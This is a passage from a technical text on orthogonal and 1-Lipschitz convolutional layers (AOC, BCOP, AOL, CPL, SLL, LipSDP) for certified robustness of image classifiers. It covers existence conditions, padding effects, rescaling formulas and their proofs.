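where K_RKO is a reshaped orthogonal kernel of size s×s and K_BCOP has size (k + 1 − s)×(k + 1 − s). The merged kernel has size k×k, and the layer applies it with stride s. For a 3×3 kernel with stride 2, both parts are 2×2. For stride 1 the reshaped part is unnecessary, and for k = s the BCOP part is.

The number c of channels between the two parts has to be chosen so that both have orthonormal rows or both have orthonormal columns. AOC sets it to

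c = max(c_in, ⌊c_out/s²⌋).

With stride 2, a layer from 64 to 128 channels has c = 64, so the BCOP part is square and the reshaped matrix is 128×256 with orthonormal rows. A layer from 16 to 128 channels has c = 32, so the BCOP part has orthonormal columns and the reshaped matrix is 128×128. Setting c = 16 for this layer would also be valid, with a square BCOP part and a 128×64 reshaped matrix, but it would offer less freedom.

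In the first case, AOC orthogonalizes matrices with 40,960 entries in total. A 3×3 BCOP layer on rearranged pixels would have 256 input channels. It would orthogonalize one 128×256 matrix and four 256×128 matrices, with 163,840 entries in total.

The remaining variants need little extra work:

- A grouped convolution splits the channels into g groups and convolves each separately. Its full matrix is block-diagonal, so it is orthogonal exactly when each group's kernel is, and AOC can build the g smaller kernels in parallel.
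- A dilated convolution spreads the weights d positions apart, which replaces T(θ) by T(dθ). If T is unitary at every frequency, so is the dilated version, provided the circular padding grows to match.
- A transposed convolution applies the transposed matrix, which turns orthonormal rows into orthonormal columns. With stride 2 it doubles the width and height, as networks that output images often need to do. Layers that imitate strides by rearranging pixels cannot do this directly.

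BCOP needs at least two channels per group, so it cannot handle the extreme case of grouping, where each group has one channel. This is a minor limitation at stride 1, because very few small one-channel kernels are orthogonal. For one-channel groups, Boissin and colleagues suggest the skew-symmetric exponential, whose kernels are wider.

AOC also speeds up the merging. Block convolution is associative, so neighbouring factors can be merged in any order as long as their sequence is preserved. A 5×5 kernel has eight two-tap factors. Li and colleagues' code merges them one after another, while AOC merges neighbouring pairs in parallel, reducing eight kernels to one in three rounds. Each merge runs as an ordinary convolution of one kernel with the other, which graphics processors do efficiently.

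## When an orthogonal convolution exists: padding, stride and channels

Block convolution builds orthogonal kernels for many combinations of width, stride and channel count, but for some combinations there is nothing to build. A kernel with one channel, two taps (a, b) and circular padding is the smallest example. Each row of the layer's matrix holds a and b side by side, and the next row holds the same pair one position further on. The rows have length 1 only if

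a² + b² = 1,

and neighbouring rows, which overlap in one position, are perpendicular only if

ab = 0.

One tap is therefore 0 and the other is 1 or −1. The layer can leave the signal in place or shift it by one position, and it can flip the sign, but it cannot average or compare neighbouring values.

### One channel per group

Hu and colleagues extend this to k×k kernels. They prove that a one-channel convolution with stride 1 and circular padding preserves lengths only if its kernel has a single non-zero tap, equal to 1 or −1. There is a short proof for images at least 2k − 1 pixels wide and high. If we list the non-zero taps in reading order and shift a copy of the kernel so that its first tap lands on the original's last tap, no other non-zero taps overlap. The inner product of the two corresponding rows of the convolution matrix is therefore the first tap times the last. If these were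 different taps, the rows would be distinct and orthogonality would require the product to be zero. Neither tap is zero, so they must be the same tap.

The theorem needs some size condition, since the Cayley example (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) is orthogonal on a ring of three positions. Hu and colleagues state it without one. Their proof relies on two facts, that the squares of the taps add up to 1 and that the taps add up to 1 or −1, and this kernel satisfies both. The omission hardly matters in practice, because an image five pixels wide is large enough for a 3×3 kernel.

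A grouped convolution is orthogonal exactly when each group's kernel is, so the theorem covers depthwise convolutions, where each channel is its own group. An orthogonal depthwise layer with small kernels can only shift each channel and flip its sign. With 3×3 kernels, each channel has 18 choices (nine positions and two signs), and gradient descent cannot move between them in small steps.

Two channels per group are enough to avoid the theorem's restriction, because a rank-1 2×2 matrix can project onto any line through the origin. A 3×3 block-convolution kernel with two channels has up to five degrees of freedom, one for the initial rotation and one for each of the four projections.

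The skew-symmetric exponential, which Boissin and colleagues recommend for depthwise layers, also falls outside the theorem, because the exact exponential of a one-channel kernel spreads over the whole image and so fails the size condition. Truncating the series gives a small kernel with several taps. By the theorem, such a kernel is never exactly orthogonal on a large image, however many terms the series includes, though the error can be tiny.

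### Kernel width, stride and channel count

In *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks*, Achour, Malgouyres and Mamalet (2021) worked out which layer shapes allow an orthogonal kernel under circular padding. A layer with c_in input channels, c_out output channels, a k×k kernel and stride s takes in c_in·s² new values and produces c_out values for every s×s block of pixels.

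- If c_out ≤ c_in·s², orthogonality means orthonormal rows, and an orthogonal kernel exists exactly when c_out ≤ c_in·k².
- If c_out ≥ c_in·s², orthogonality means orthonormal columns, and an orthogonal kernel exists exactly when s ≤ k.

The theorem assumes that the kernel fits inside the image and that k is odd, although the argument works for even k too. For one-dimensional signals, s² and k² become s and k.

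The two conditions are necessary because the rank of the layer's matrix is limited. Each window covers c_in·k² input values, so a layer with n×n output positions uses at most c_in·k²·n² values, and the rank cannot exceed that number. Orthonormal rows require rank c_out·n², so c_out ≤ c_in·k². Orthonormal columns require rank c_in·s²·n², so s ≤ k.

Achour and colleagues show that the conditions are also sufficient by constructing a kernel that only copies values. Each output channel copies one input channel at one fixed position in the window, and no two output channels copy the same value. Any output channels left over are zero. One such kernel is enough to satisfy the theorem, so the theorem guarantees very little about what a layer of a given shape can learn.

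| Layer | Channels | Kernel | Stride | Condition | Orthogonal kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer on a colour image | 3 → 64 | 3×3 | 1 | 1 ≤ 3 | yes, orthonormal columns |
| Layer inside a stage | 64 → 64 | 3×3 | 1 | 64 ≤ 576 | yes, square matrix |
| Downsampling layer | 64 → 128 | 3×3 | 2 | 128 ≤ 576 | yes, orthonormal rows |
| Downsampling shortcut in a ResNet | 64 → 128 | 1×1 | 2 | 128 ≤ 64 | none |

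The ResNet shortcut has no orthogonal version because its 1×1 kernel with stride 2 uses only one pixel from each 2×2 block. It would have to produce 128 independent outputs from that pixel's 64 values. With 64 output channels, an orthogonal version exists, such as one that copies that pixel unchanged.

An orthogonal kernel exists whenever the stride s is at most the kernel width k. Achour and colleagues listed all 49,152 shapes with up to 64 input and 64 output channels, strides of 1, 2 or 4 and kernel widths of 1, 3, 5 or 7, and found orthogonal kernels for 44,924 of them. The other 4,228 all have a stride wider than the kernel.

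### What goes wrong at the border

With circular padding, every window is full, and an unstrided kernel applies each of its weights to every input pixel. Without wrapping, neither is true near the border.

Suppose the layer uses no padding and computes outputs only where the whole window fits inside the image. In one dimension, the first input position then lies in a single window, under the first tap. For its column to have length 1, the squares of the first taps, summed over the output channels, must equal 1. The same goes for the last position and the last taps. A position in the middle passes under every tap, so the squares of all the taps must also add up to 1, but the first and last taps alone already contribute 2. Achour and colleagues conclude that no unpadded convolution with stride 1 has orthonormal columns if it has at least as many output as input channels and the image is at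 least 2k − 1 wide. (A kernel of width 1 is an exception, since its first and last taps coincide.)

Leaving out padding, however, only removes the rows whose windows wrap around, and the remaining rows stay orthonormal. A kernel that is orthogonal with circular padding and has no more output than input channels therefore still gives a 1-Lipschitz layer that preserves the gradient's length in backpropagation. But each 3×3 layer removes two pixels from the width and height, so a 32×32 image shrinks to 2×2 after 15 layers.

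Most image networks pad the border with zeros to keep the spatial size constant. Achour and colleagues proved that if a convolution with this padding and stride 1 is orthogonal, only the centre weight of each filter can be non-zero. The layer is then a 1×1 convolution, which mixes channels but not neighbouring pixels.

The proof for orthonormal rows compares three outputs. The leftmost output uses only the centre tap and the taps to its right, the rightmost only the centre tap and the taps to its left, and an output in the middle uses all of them. All three rows must have length 1, so the taps on either side of the centre must be zero. Even a plain shift is not orthogonal, because moving (x₁, x₂, x₃) one place to the left gives (x₂, x₃, 0), which loses x₁.

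The exact skew-symmetric exponential is orthogonal under zero padding, which is consistent with the theorem. The theorem covers only layers that use the same kernel everywhere, and this layer's effective kernel changes near the border.

As with the cropped Fourier layers, using an orthogonal circular kernel with zero padding can shorten vectors but not lengthen them, so the certificate stays valid. The amount of shortening depends on the size of the feature map. A 3×3 window crosses the border at 12% of the positions on a 32×32 map and at 44% on an 8×8 map, so vectors can shrink more in the deeper layers, which work on small maps.

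Exact orthogonality at the border is not obviously worth much accuracy. In their shift-based network on CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues compared both paddings with and without a positional embedding, a learned pattern that is added to the input of each block and tells the network where each pixel is. Certified accuracy at 36/255 was:

| Padding | Without positional embedding | With positional embedding |
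|---|---|---|
| Circular | 72.1% | 73.2% |
| Zero | 72.4% | 72.6% |

Hu and colleagues read this as evidence that zero padding helps mainly by showing the network where the border is. In their view, once the network has that information from elsewhere, circular padding does better because it preserves lengths exactly. The results fit this explanation, but the gaps are only 0.3 and 0.6 points. Xu and colleagues' larger gain from zero padding came from a network without shifts, so the two results are not directly comparable.

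### A penalty instead of a construction

Achour and colleagues argue that with zero padding or none, approximate orthogonality may keep most of the benefits that exact orthogonality rules out. One way to get it is to train an ordinary kernel and add a penalty to the loss. Wang and colleagues proposed a suitable penalty in *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks*. It takes the inner product of each output channel's filter with every filter, itself included, at every shift that is a multiple of the stride. The result should be 1 for a filter with itself unshifted, and 0 otherwise. The penalty L is the sum of the squared deviations. For the one-channel kernel (a, b) it is

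L = (a² + b² − 1)² + 2(ab)²,

which is zero exactly when the two conditions at the start of this section hold. The kernel (1/√2, 1/√2), whose reshaped matrix looks perfectly orthogonal, gets L = 1/2.

If the matrix has more rows than columns, its rows can't all be orthonormal, so L would never reach zero. Achour and colleagues subtract the unavoidable part, c_out − c_in·s², so that L = 0 means the layer is orthogonal in either case.

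Training never brings L to exactly zero, and L does not depend on the image size while the layer's matrix does. A tiny L might in principle hide a large error on a large image. To rule this out, let E be KKᵀ − I for a layer matrix K that should have orthonormal rows, or KᵀK − I for one that should have orthonormal columns. The squares of the singular values that ought to equal 1 then differ from 1 by at most the spectral norm of E. For circular padding, an n×n output and an input at least 2k − 1 wide, Achour and colleagues proved that

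‖E‖_F² = n²·L and ‖E‖² ≤ α·L,

where the first norm is the Frobenius norm and the second is the spectral norm. The constant α is c_out·(2⌊(k − 1)/s⌋ + 1)² for rows and c_in·(2k − 1)² for columns.

The Frobenius error grows with the image because it adds up deviations over all positions, while the spectral bound stays the same. For rows, each row of E holds the inner products of one filter with the filters it overlaps, and there are at most α of these, whatever the image size. The spectral norm of a symmetric matrix is at most its largest row sum of absolute values, which here is at most √(α·L) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

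Achour and colleagues give the example of a 3×3 layer with 128 input and output channels and stride 2, for which α = 9 × 128 = 1,152. If training reaches L = 10⁻⁶, the spectral norm of E is at most 0.034, and the singular values lie between 0.98 and 1.02 on images of every size. On a 1000×1000 output the Frobenius error would be 1, which would give almost no information about individual singular values. The layer's norm can still be as high as 1.017, and 20 such layers could stretch a perturbation by 40%, so a certificate has to account for the excess over 1.

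To see whether training reaches such values, they minimized the penalty alone for each of the 44,924 feasible shapes. When the matrix was not square, the kernel became almost perfectly orthogonal. Square matrices, where c_out = c_in·s², often failed to become orthogonal, and some ended with singular values near 0 and others above 1. Over 100 random starts per shape, only 14% of the runs on square layers succeeded. This is a problem because the most common layers, with equal input and output channels and stride 1, are square.

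Achour and colleagues don't identify the cause, but they note that dense layers don't have the problem. It may arise partly because the space of square orthogonal kernels is disconnected, so when a kernel starts between two pieces, it isn't obvious which one it should move toward. Most singular values were close to 1 even in the failed runs, so the damage may be limited in practice.

As the image grew from 5 to 1,024 pixels wide, the extreme singular values barely changed for kernels with L ≤ 0.001. For the failed kernels, which had L ≥ 0.02, the largest singular value rose and the smallest fell. A larger image samples more frequencies, including some where the singular values peak or dip that a small image doesn't sample.

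For their image classifiers, Achour and colleagues avoided square layers by alternating between C and C + 2 channels. With a penalty weight of 0.1 or 0.01, a nine-convolution network on CIFAR-10 had higher clean accuracy than the same network with Cayley layers and similar accuracy under a gradient-based attack of radius 36/255. They did not report certified accuracy, so the comparison does not show how much the looser norms would reduce it.

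### Ways around the limits

The existence theorem still applies when a layer gets its stride by rearranging pixels into channels, as the Cayley, SOC and BCOP layers do. With stride s, a k×k kernel applied after the rearrangement covers an sk×sk window of the original image, so the effective kernel is always at least as wide as the stride. For the ResNet shortcut, a 1×1 layer from 256 rearranged channels to 128 can have orthonormal rows, and it is equivalent to a 2×2 kernel with stride 2.

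The larger matrices can be very slow to orthogonalize. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* points out that where the time grows with the cube of the channel count, a stride of s can increase it by a factor of s⁶, or 64 when s = 2.

When the input and output channel counts differ, SOC adds input channels of zeros or drops output channels. This is exact, but the kernel must have the larger count for both input and output. For a first layer that maps 3 colour channels to 64, a 3×3 kernel then has 36,864 weights instead of 1,728.

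A stride removes rows from the convolution's matrix, just as dropping outputs does. If the unstrided kernel has orthonormal rows, the remaining rows are still orthonormal, which gives a simple way to build a strided orthogonal layer when the channel count does not grow. But going from 64 to 64 channels with stride 2 keeps only a quarter of the values, and networks usually double the channels at that point to keep half.

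AOC's merged kernels handle the doubling case without rearranging pixels, but they require s ≤ k. Its designers say this restriction excludes nothing, because no orthogonal kernel exists when the stride is larger than the kernel. By the theorem of Achour and colleagues, that is true for orthonormal columns but not always for orthonormal rows. For example, a 1×1 kernel with stride 2 and 64 channels in and out can be orthogonal. The omission is minor, since such a layer ignores three in four pixels. Boissin and colleagues test that their library, which includes AOC, rejects the shapes the theorem rules out.

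## Layers from a one-layer matrix inequality: AOL, CPL and SLL

Orthogonal convolutions do not exist for every layer shape, and with zero padding a single shared kernel cannot be orthogonal and still mix neighbouring pixels. Requiring a layer only to be 1-Lipschitz avoids both limits, because any weights meet this condition once divided by a large enough number. But dividing by more than necessary shrinks the margins. Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* that the rescalings in several 1-Lipschitz layers with quite different origins are all solutions of the same matrix inequality.

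### The condition and its proof

Let W be any matrix and let T be a diagonal matrix with positive entries T_i such that

WᵀW ⪯ T.

Then both of these layers are 1-Lipschitz:

g(x) = WT^(−1/2)x + b,

h(x) = x − 2WT⁻¹σ(Wᵀx + b).

The second layer, h, needs a slope-restricted activation σ, such as ReLU, tanh or the sigmoid. In g, the factor T^(−1/2) divides column i of W by √T_i. In h, each hidden unit has its own column of W, which connects it to both the input and the output.

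If two inputs to g differ by d, the squared distance between the outputs is dᵀT^(−1/2)WᵀWT^(−1/2)d. This is at most dᵀd because WᵀW ⪯ T, so g is 1-Lipschitz.

For h, take two inputs x and y and write

d = x − y, v = Wᵀd, u = σ(Wᵀx + b) − σ(Wᵀy + b).

Here v is the change in the activation's input and u is the change in its output. Expanding the square gives

‖h(x) − h(y)‖² = ‖d − 2WT⁻¹u‖² = ‖d‖² − 4vᵀT⁻¹u + 4uᵀT⁻¹WᵀWT⁻¹u.

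By the condition, replacing WᵀW by T can only increase the last term, which becomes 4uᵀT⁻¹u. Because T is diagonal, the result splits into one term per unit:

‖h(x) − h(y)‖² ≤ ‖d‖² − 4 Σ_i u_i(v_i − u_i)/T_i.

A slope-restricted activation has u_i = s_i·v_i for some s_i between 0 and 1, so u_i(v_i − u_i) = s_i(1 − s_i)v_i², which is never negative. The subtracted sum is therefore nonnegative, so ‖h(x) − h(y)‖ ≤ ‖d‖.

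MaxMin is not slope-restricted, and Araujo and colleagues exclude it from h. With MaxMin and W = T = I, h(x) would be x − 2·MaxMin(x). This map sends (0, 3) to (−6, 3) and (1, 2) to (−3, 0), which triples the distance between the two points. The layer g contains no activation, so a network can apply MaxMin or any other 1-Lipschitz activation after it.

Using the column's own weights to write back may look arbitrary. Araujo and colleagues also give a condition for the more general layer x ↦ Hx + Gσ(Wᵀx + b). It requires a diagonal matrix Λ with non-negative entries for which the block matrix with rows

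(I − HᵀH, −HᵀG − WΛ) and (−GᵀH − ΛWᵀ, 2Λ − GᵀG)

has no negative eigenvalue. With a plain skip connection, H = I and the top-left block is zero. A symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues can have a zero diagonal block only if the blocks beside it are zero too, which forces G = −WΛ. What is left of the condition is WᵀW ⪯ T with T = 2Λ⁻¹, so this condition certifies no other layer with a plain skip connection. Similar inequalities can couple the weights of several layers.

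### How much of the gradient survives

For ReLU, the Jacobian of h depends only on which units are active (have a positive input). If W_A and T_A contain the columns and entries of the active units, it is

I − 2W_A·T_A⁻¹·W_Aᵀ.

If the columns of W are orthogonal and each T_i is the squared length of its column, this matrix is a reflection, like the one in a block reflector (BRO) layer. The layer then preserves the gradient's length everywhere, although ReLU alone does not. Unlike in BRO, the set of reflected directions changes with the input.

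When T_i is larger than the squared length of its column w, the layer loses some of the gradient. If unit i is the only active one, the layer multiplies the direction of w by 1 − 2‖w‖²/T_i. This factor is −1 for T_i = ‖w‖² and 0 for T_i = 2‖w‖², where the layer erases the direction. For T_i = 10‖w‖² it is 0.8, because the unit has little effect and the skip connection carries the signal. In g, the same T_i gives a column of length only 0.32. Araujo and colleagues credit the skip connection with reducing vanishing gradients. The calculation supports this when T is very loose, but not when it is moderately loose.

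### Four choices of T

For a given W, the condition is linear in T, so finding the best T is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization problem. Control engineers usually solve such problems numerically, but a network needs a new T after every weight update. Araujo and colleagues therefore look for formulas for T that automatically satisfy the condition, and show that existing layers already use some of these formulas.

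| Choice of T | Linear layer g | Residual layer h |
|---|---|---|
| ‖W‖²·I | spectral normalization | CPL |
| I, with W constrained so that WᵀW = I | orthogonal layer | reflections of the active units |
| row sums of the absolute values in WᵀW | AOL | SLL with equal weights q |
| the same row sums, weighted by trainable q | AOL with rescaled columns | SLL |

The first choice works because no eigenvalue of WᵀW exceeds ‖W‖². It preserves the norm of inputs along at least one direction, but it divides every column by the same number, even columns that are already short.

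### CPL as a step downhill

The convex potential layer (CPL) came before the general condition. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, derived it by treating a residual network as a flow, in which x moves continuously according to dx/dt = F(x) and each layer takes one step. Suppose that F is the downhill direction −∇f of a convex function f, which they call the potential. If x and z are two points moving with the flow, then ‖x − z‖² changes at the rate

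−2(x − z)ᵀ(∇f(x) − ∇f(z)),

which is never positive for a convex f. Two points can therefore never drift apart.

Their potential is f(x) = Σ_i φ(w_iᵀx + b_i), where w_i is a column of W and φ is a convex function with derivative σ. For ReLU, φ(t) = max(0, t)²/2. The gradient of f is Wσ(Wᵀx + b), which explains why the layer uses the same weights before and after the activation.

A network takes finite steps, x − η∇f(x), and too long a step can push points apart. For the one-dimensional potential f(x) = Lx²/2, the step multiplies x by 1 − ηL, which has size at most 1 only if η is between 0 and 2/L. Meunier and colleagues proved that the same limit works for every convex f whose gradient is L-Lipschitz. Here L = ‖W‖², and taking the longest allowed step gives

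x − (2/‖W‖²)·Wσ(Wᵀx + b).

The longest step also preserves the most information. In the one-dimensional example, η = 2/L sends x to −x, while η = 1/L sends every point to the minimum at 0 and so loses all information about x. Meunier and colleagues point out that the layer is a Householder activation when the weight matrix has a single column, b = 0 and the nonlinearity is ReLU.

Two of the orthogonal layers can also be derived from a flow. If F(x) = Ax with A skew-symmetric, a midpoint step gives the Cayley transform, and the exact solution of the flow equation gives the matrix exponential used in SOC.

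In practice CPL estimates ‖W‖ by power iteration, which approaches the norm from below and so can understate it.

Meunier and colleagues claim that some 1-Lipschitz linear maps cannot be built from any number of linear steps of this type. This appears to be a mistake, at least for dense layers. A linear step multiplies x by a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between −1 and 1. By the singular value decomposition, any square matrix of norm at most 1 is the product of an orthogonal matrix, a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1, and another orthogonal matrix. The diagonal matrix is one such step. In d dimensions, each orthogonal matrix is a product of at most d reflections, which are also such steps, so 2d + 1 steps are enough.

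### AOL: row sums instead of the norm

Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, introduced a choice of T that needs no iteration. Let G = WᵀW, whose entry G_ij is the inner product of columns i and j of W. The almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) is g with

T_i = Σ_j |G_ij|.

To see that this satisfies the condition, take any vector z. Since 2ab ≤ a² + b²,

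zᵀGz ≤ Σ_ij |G_ij|·|z_i|·|z_j| ≤ Σ_ij |G_ij|·(z_i² + z_j²)/2 = Σ_i T_i·z_i²,

where the last step uses the symmetry of G. If a column is zero, T_i is zero too, and the layer simply leaves that column at zero.

If the columns of W are perpendicular and all have length 3, then G = 9I, every row sum is 9, and AOL divides W by 3, which makes the columns orthonormal. AOL also makes perpendicular columns orthonormal when their lengths differ. If the lengths are 1 and 3, AOL divides each column by its own length, while spectral normalization divides both by 3 and leaves the first with length 1/3.

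When columns overlap, AOL can divide by too much. Take three columns of length 1 in the plane, pointing at 0°, 60° and −60°. The matrix G then has the rows

(1, 0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 1, −0.5), (0.5, −0.5, 1).

Every absolute row sum is 2, but the eigenvalues of G are 1.5, 1.5 and 0. The rescaled matrix therefore has norm √(1.5/2) ≈ 0.87, and twenty such layers in a row keep at most 6% of a vector's length. The norm is below 1 because the −0.5 partly cancels the other overlaps, and taking absolute values removes its minus sign. If all the off-diagonal entries were +0.5, the largest eigenvalue would be 2 and the rescaled norm would be 1.

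Spectral normalization does better here because WWᵀ is 1.5 times the identity, so dividing W by √1.5 makes its two rows orthonormal. Applying the AOL rule to the rows of W instead of its columns gives the same result. This suggests rescaling rows whenever a layer has fewer outputs than inputs, since its columns cannot all be perpendicular unless some are zero. In their main networks, Prach and Lampert avoid the problem by applying a square layer and keeping only some of its output channels.

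Araujo and colleagues proved that, among all T for which T − G is diagonally dominant, AOL's T brings the rescaled matrix V = WT^(−1/2) closest to having orthonormal columns, as measured by either the trace or the Frobenius norm of I − VᵀV. Diagonally dominant means that each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The trace is Σ_i (1 − G_ii/T_i), so reducing any T_i lowers it, but diagonal dominance requires T_i to be at least the sum of the absolute values in row i of G. The condition itself does not require diagonal dominance. In the three-column example, T = 1.5·I also satisfies it and lowers the trace from 1.5 to 1. Araujo and colleagues suggest searching for the best T without this restriction, but consider that practical only for small examples.

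### SLL and its trainable weights

SDP-based Lipschitz layers (SLL) are residual layers h with one more trainable positive number q_i per column:

T_i = Σ_j |G_ij|·q_j/q_i.

Araujo and colleagues use the Gershgorin circle theorem, which locates a matrix's eigenvalues from its row sums, to prove that this T satisfies the condition. AOL's inequality gives a shorter proof. Multiplying column i of W by q_i turns G_ij into q_i·q_j·G_ij. Applying the inequality to the rescaled matrix and then undoing the multiplication on both sides gives the condition.

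The weights q matter when columns have very different lengths. Suppose two columns have lengths 1 and 10 and meet at 60°, so that G has rows (1, 5) and (5, 100). AOL gives T = (6, 105), and the rescaled matrix has singular values 1 and 0.35. With q = (1, 0.1), T becomes (1.5, 150) and the singular values are 1 and 0.58, so the rescaled matrix is closer to orthogonal. The entry 1.5 violates diagonal dominance, so this T lies outside the set in which AOL is optimal.

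With ReLU, the activation Araujo and colleagues use, the extra variables q_i don't make the layer more expressive, although they expected them to. Replacing each column w_i by q_i·w_i and each bias b_i by q_i·b_i, and setting all the weights to 1, multiplies T_i by q_i². Because ReLU(q_i·t) = q_i·ReLU(t) for positive q_i, all the factors of q_i cancel and the layer computes the same function. The residual version of AOL can therefore represent every function that an SLL layer with trainable weights can, although the weights may change how training proceeds. SLL's advantage over CPL is that each unit has its own T_i.

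To avoid dividing by zero, the first published code used q_j/(q_i + ε) with ε = 10⁻⁶ in place of q_j/q_i, which makes T too small. For a layer with one column w and q = 1, this stretches distances along w by only 2 parts in a million. But if training drives q down to ε, T is half its correct value and the layer triples distances along w. After Kai Hu reported the problem, Araujo and colleagues published corrected results. Their corrected layer replaces q_i with exp(q_i), which is always positive and needs no ε. They also tested training with the old formula and evaluating with the exact one, which gave similar results.

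### The convolutional form

A convolution's matrix is too large for computing G directly, but its columns are shifted copies of a few filters. Let K_bc(p) be the weight that connects input channel c to output channel b at offset p. The inner product of two columns that belong to input channels a and c, at positions s apart, is

M_ac(s) = Σ_b Σ_p K_ba(p)·K_bc(p + s),

which depends on the distance s but not on where in the image the columns are. The row sum for channel c is therefore

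T_c = Σ_a Σ_s |M_ac(s)|.

For a k×k kernel, s runs over the (2k − 1)×(2k − 1) offsets at which two copies of the window overlap. With a 3×3 kernel and 64 input channels, each T_c is a sum of 1,600 absolute values. The layer divides the weights applied to input channel c by √T_c.

For the one-channel kernel (1/√2, 1/√2), the inner products at shifts −1, 0 and 1 are 1/2, 1 and 1/2. Their sum is T = 2, and the rescaled kernel (1/2, 1/2) has a gain of exactly 1 on constant signals. A 3×3 kernel that only shifts the image has T = 1, so AOL leaves it unchanged, whereas rescaling by the bound from the reshaped kernel divides it by 3.

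Prach and Lampert compute these factors once per batch, and the amount of computation does not depend on the image size. SLL uses the same formula with weights q_a/q_c, one per channel. In CPL and SLL, Wᵀ is an ordinary convolution, and W is the transposed convolution with the same kernel.

The proof starts from a convolution with enough padding to include every window that touches the image. Each input value is then multiplied by every weight for its channel, so the inner products are exactly M_ac(s). Near the border some neighbours are missing, which only makes the row sums smaller, so T_c is still large enough. A layer with less padding gives the same outputs with some removed, which cannot increase the norm, so the bound also holds for zero padding and no padding. It holds with strides too, because they only discard outputs.

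The argument assumes that the padded values do not depend on the input. Circular padding violates this assumption, but Prach and Lampert note that an almost identical proof works for it. On an image narrower than 2k − 1 pixels, several shifts wrap around to the same position. The bound still holds because the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. AOL therefore needs no minimum image size, unlike the check for orthogonal kernels.

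In their main text, they also allow any padding that is itself 1-Lipschitz, which excludes padding that repeats edge values. For example, a one-pixel shift with repeated edges turns (x₁, x₂, x₃) into (x₂, x₃, x₃). It sends (0, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 1), increasing the norm by a factor of √2, although T = 1 for this kernel.

In the residual layers, x and the correction must have the same size. To change the number of channels, Meunier and colleagues add channels of zeros or drop channels, as SOC does. Boissin and colleagues instead put one orthogonal AOC kernel before an SLL layer and a strided one after it, and merge both into the layer by block convolution. If all the kernels are 2×2, the result is a block with two 3×3 convolutions in the residual branch and a single strided convolution in the skip connection, much like the downsampling block of an ordinary ResNet. Boissin and colleagues also extended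 SLL to grouped and dilated convolutions.

### How orthogonal trained AOL layers are

AOL does not require the columns to be perpendicular, but overlapping columns increase T, which shrinks the layer's output and makes large margins harder to reach. Prach and Lampert argue that training therefore tends to make the weights nearly orthogonal.

To check this, they plotted JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian of a trained layer, to see how close it comes to the identity. Each diagonal entry of JᵀJ is a column's squared length divided by its row sum, which equals 1 only if the column is perpendicular to all the others. In a 3×3 convolution with 192 channels from their smallest network, most diagonal entries were close to 1 and most off-diagonal entries were very close to 0. They also compared a 32-channel AOL layer from a more conventional architecture with an ordinary convolution in the same place. Most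 off-diagonal entries were near 0 for AOL but not for the ordinary layer, although a few pairs of AOL columns were clearly not perpendicular.

This evidence is suggestive but limited, since it consists of plots for two layers, without singular values. For the 32-channel layer, the plots cover less than one ten-thousandth of the matrix, though a convolution repeats the same inner products at many positions. Prach and Lampert initialized layers that keep the input's size to the identity and all others with random orthogonal columns. The plots therefore show that training stays near orthogonality when it starts there, but not that it would reach orthogonality from arbitrary weights.

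### A tighter rescaling

The Orthogonium library of Boissin and colleagues includes a multi-step version of AOL. They say it uses the similarity between AOL and Gram iteration, which bounds a matrix's norm by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by its own transpose. They claim this version normalizes more tightly than the original, but they report no measurements of the gain.

Extra steps can help because raising G to a higher power makes its largest eigenvalue dominate, so a crude bound on the power becomes a good bound on G after taking the root. One simple version sets T_i to the square root of the i-th absolute row sum of G². This satisfies the condition because if G² ⪯ D for a diagonal D, then G ⪯ D^(1/2). In the three-column example, T_i falls from 2 to 1.73, and to 1.61 with the fourth power and fourth root. The norm of the rescaled layer rises from 0.87 to 0.93 and then 0.96.

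This simple version does not improve every column. For the columns of lengths 1 and 10, squaring raises T₁ from 6 to 23, so the short column is scaled to length 0.21 instead of 0.41. As the number of steps grows, every T_i in this example approaches ‖W‖², and the layer approaches spectral normalization.

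## Parameterizing a whole network with a known Lipschitz bound

The layers so far each have their own Lipschitz bound, and the product of these is a bound for the whole network, but it can be loose. For example, the ReLU network for |x| with weights (1, −1) and (1, 1) has a product bound of 2, although its true constant is 1. Constraining each layer to be 1-Lipschitz would halve the network's slope. Constraining all the weights together can avoid this loss, because it can account for how neighbouring layers interact through the activation between them.

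### One multiplier per activation

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) introduced such a constraint, LipSDP, in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. Take a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = Vσ(Wx + b) + c,

with a slope-restricted activation σ. Let Λ be a diagonal matrix with one non-negative number λ_i, called a multiplier, for each hidden unit. If the block matrix with rows

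(ρI, −WᵀΛ) and (−ΛW, 2Λ − VᵀV)

has no negative eigenvalue, then f has a Lipschitz constant of at most √ρ.

The proof resembles the one for a single residual layer. Let d be the difference between two inputs, v = Wd the change in what enters the activations and u the change in what leaves them. Multiplying the block matrix by the vector (d, u) from both sides gives

ρ‖d‖² − ‖Vu‖² − 2 Σ_i λ_i u_i(v_i − u_i) ≥ 0.

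Slope restriction makes every u_i(v_i − u_i) non-negative, so the change in the output, Vu, has length at most √ρ·‖d‖. Each multiplier weights one unit's slope restriction in the proof. Any multipliers that satisfy the condition give a valid bound, and a semidefinite program finds those with the smallest ρ.

For |x|, the multipliers λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 and ρ = 1 satisfy the condition, since

d² − (u₁ + u₂)² = (d − u₁ + u₂)² + 2u₁(d − u₁) + 2u₂(−d − u₂),

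and no term on the right is negative. LipSDP therefore gives the exact constant, 1. The product bound of 2 would be correct if the activation's slopes could lie anywhere between −1 and 1, because the two units could then have slopes 1 and −1 and the sum would be 2x. ReLU never decreases, and the product bound ignores this.

LipSDP never gives a larger bound than the product. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) shows that the product corresponds to one choice of multipliers. With one hidden layer, this is λ_i = ‖V‖² for every unit.

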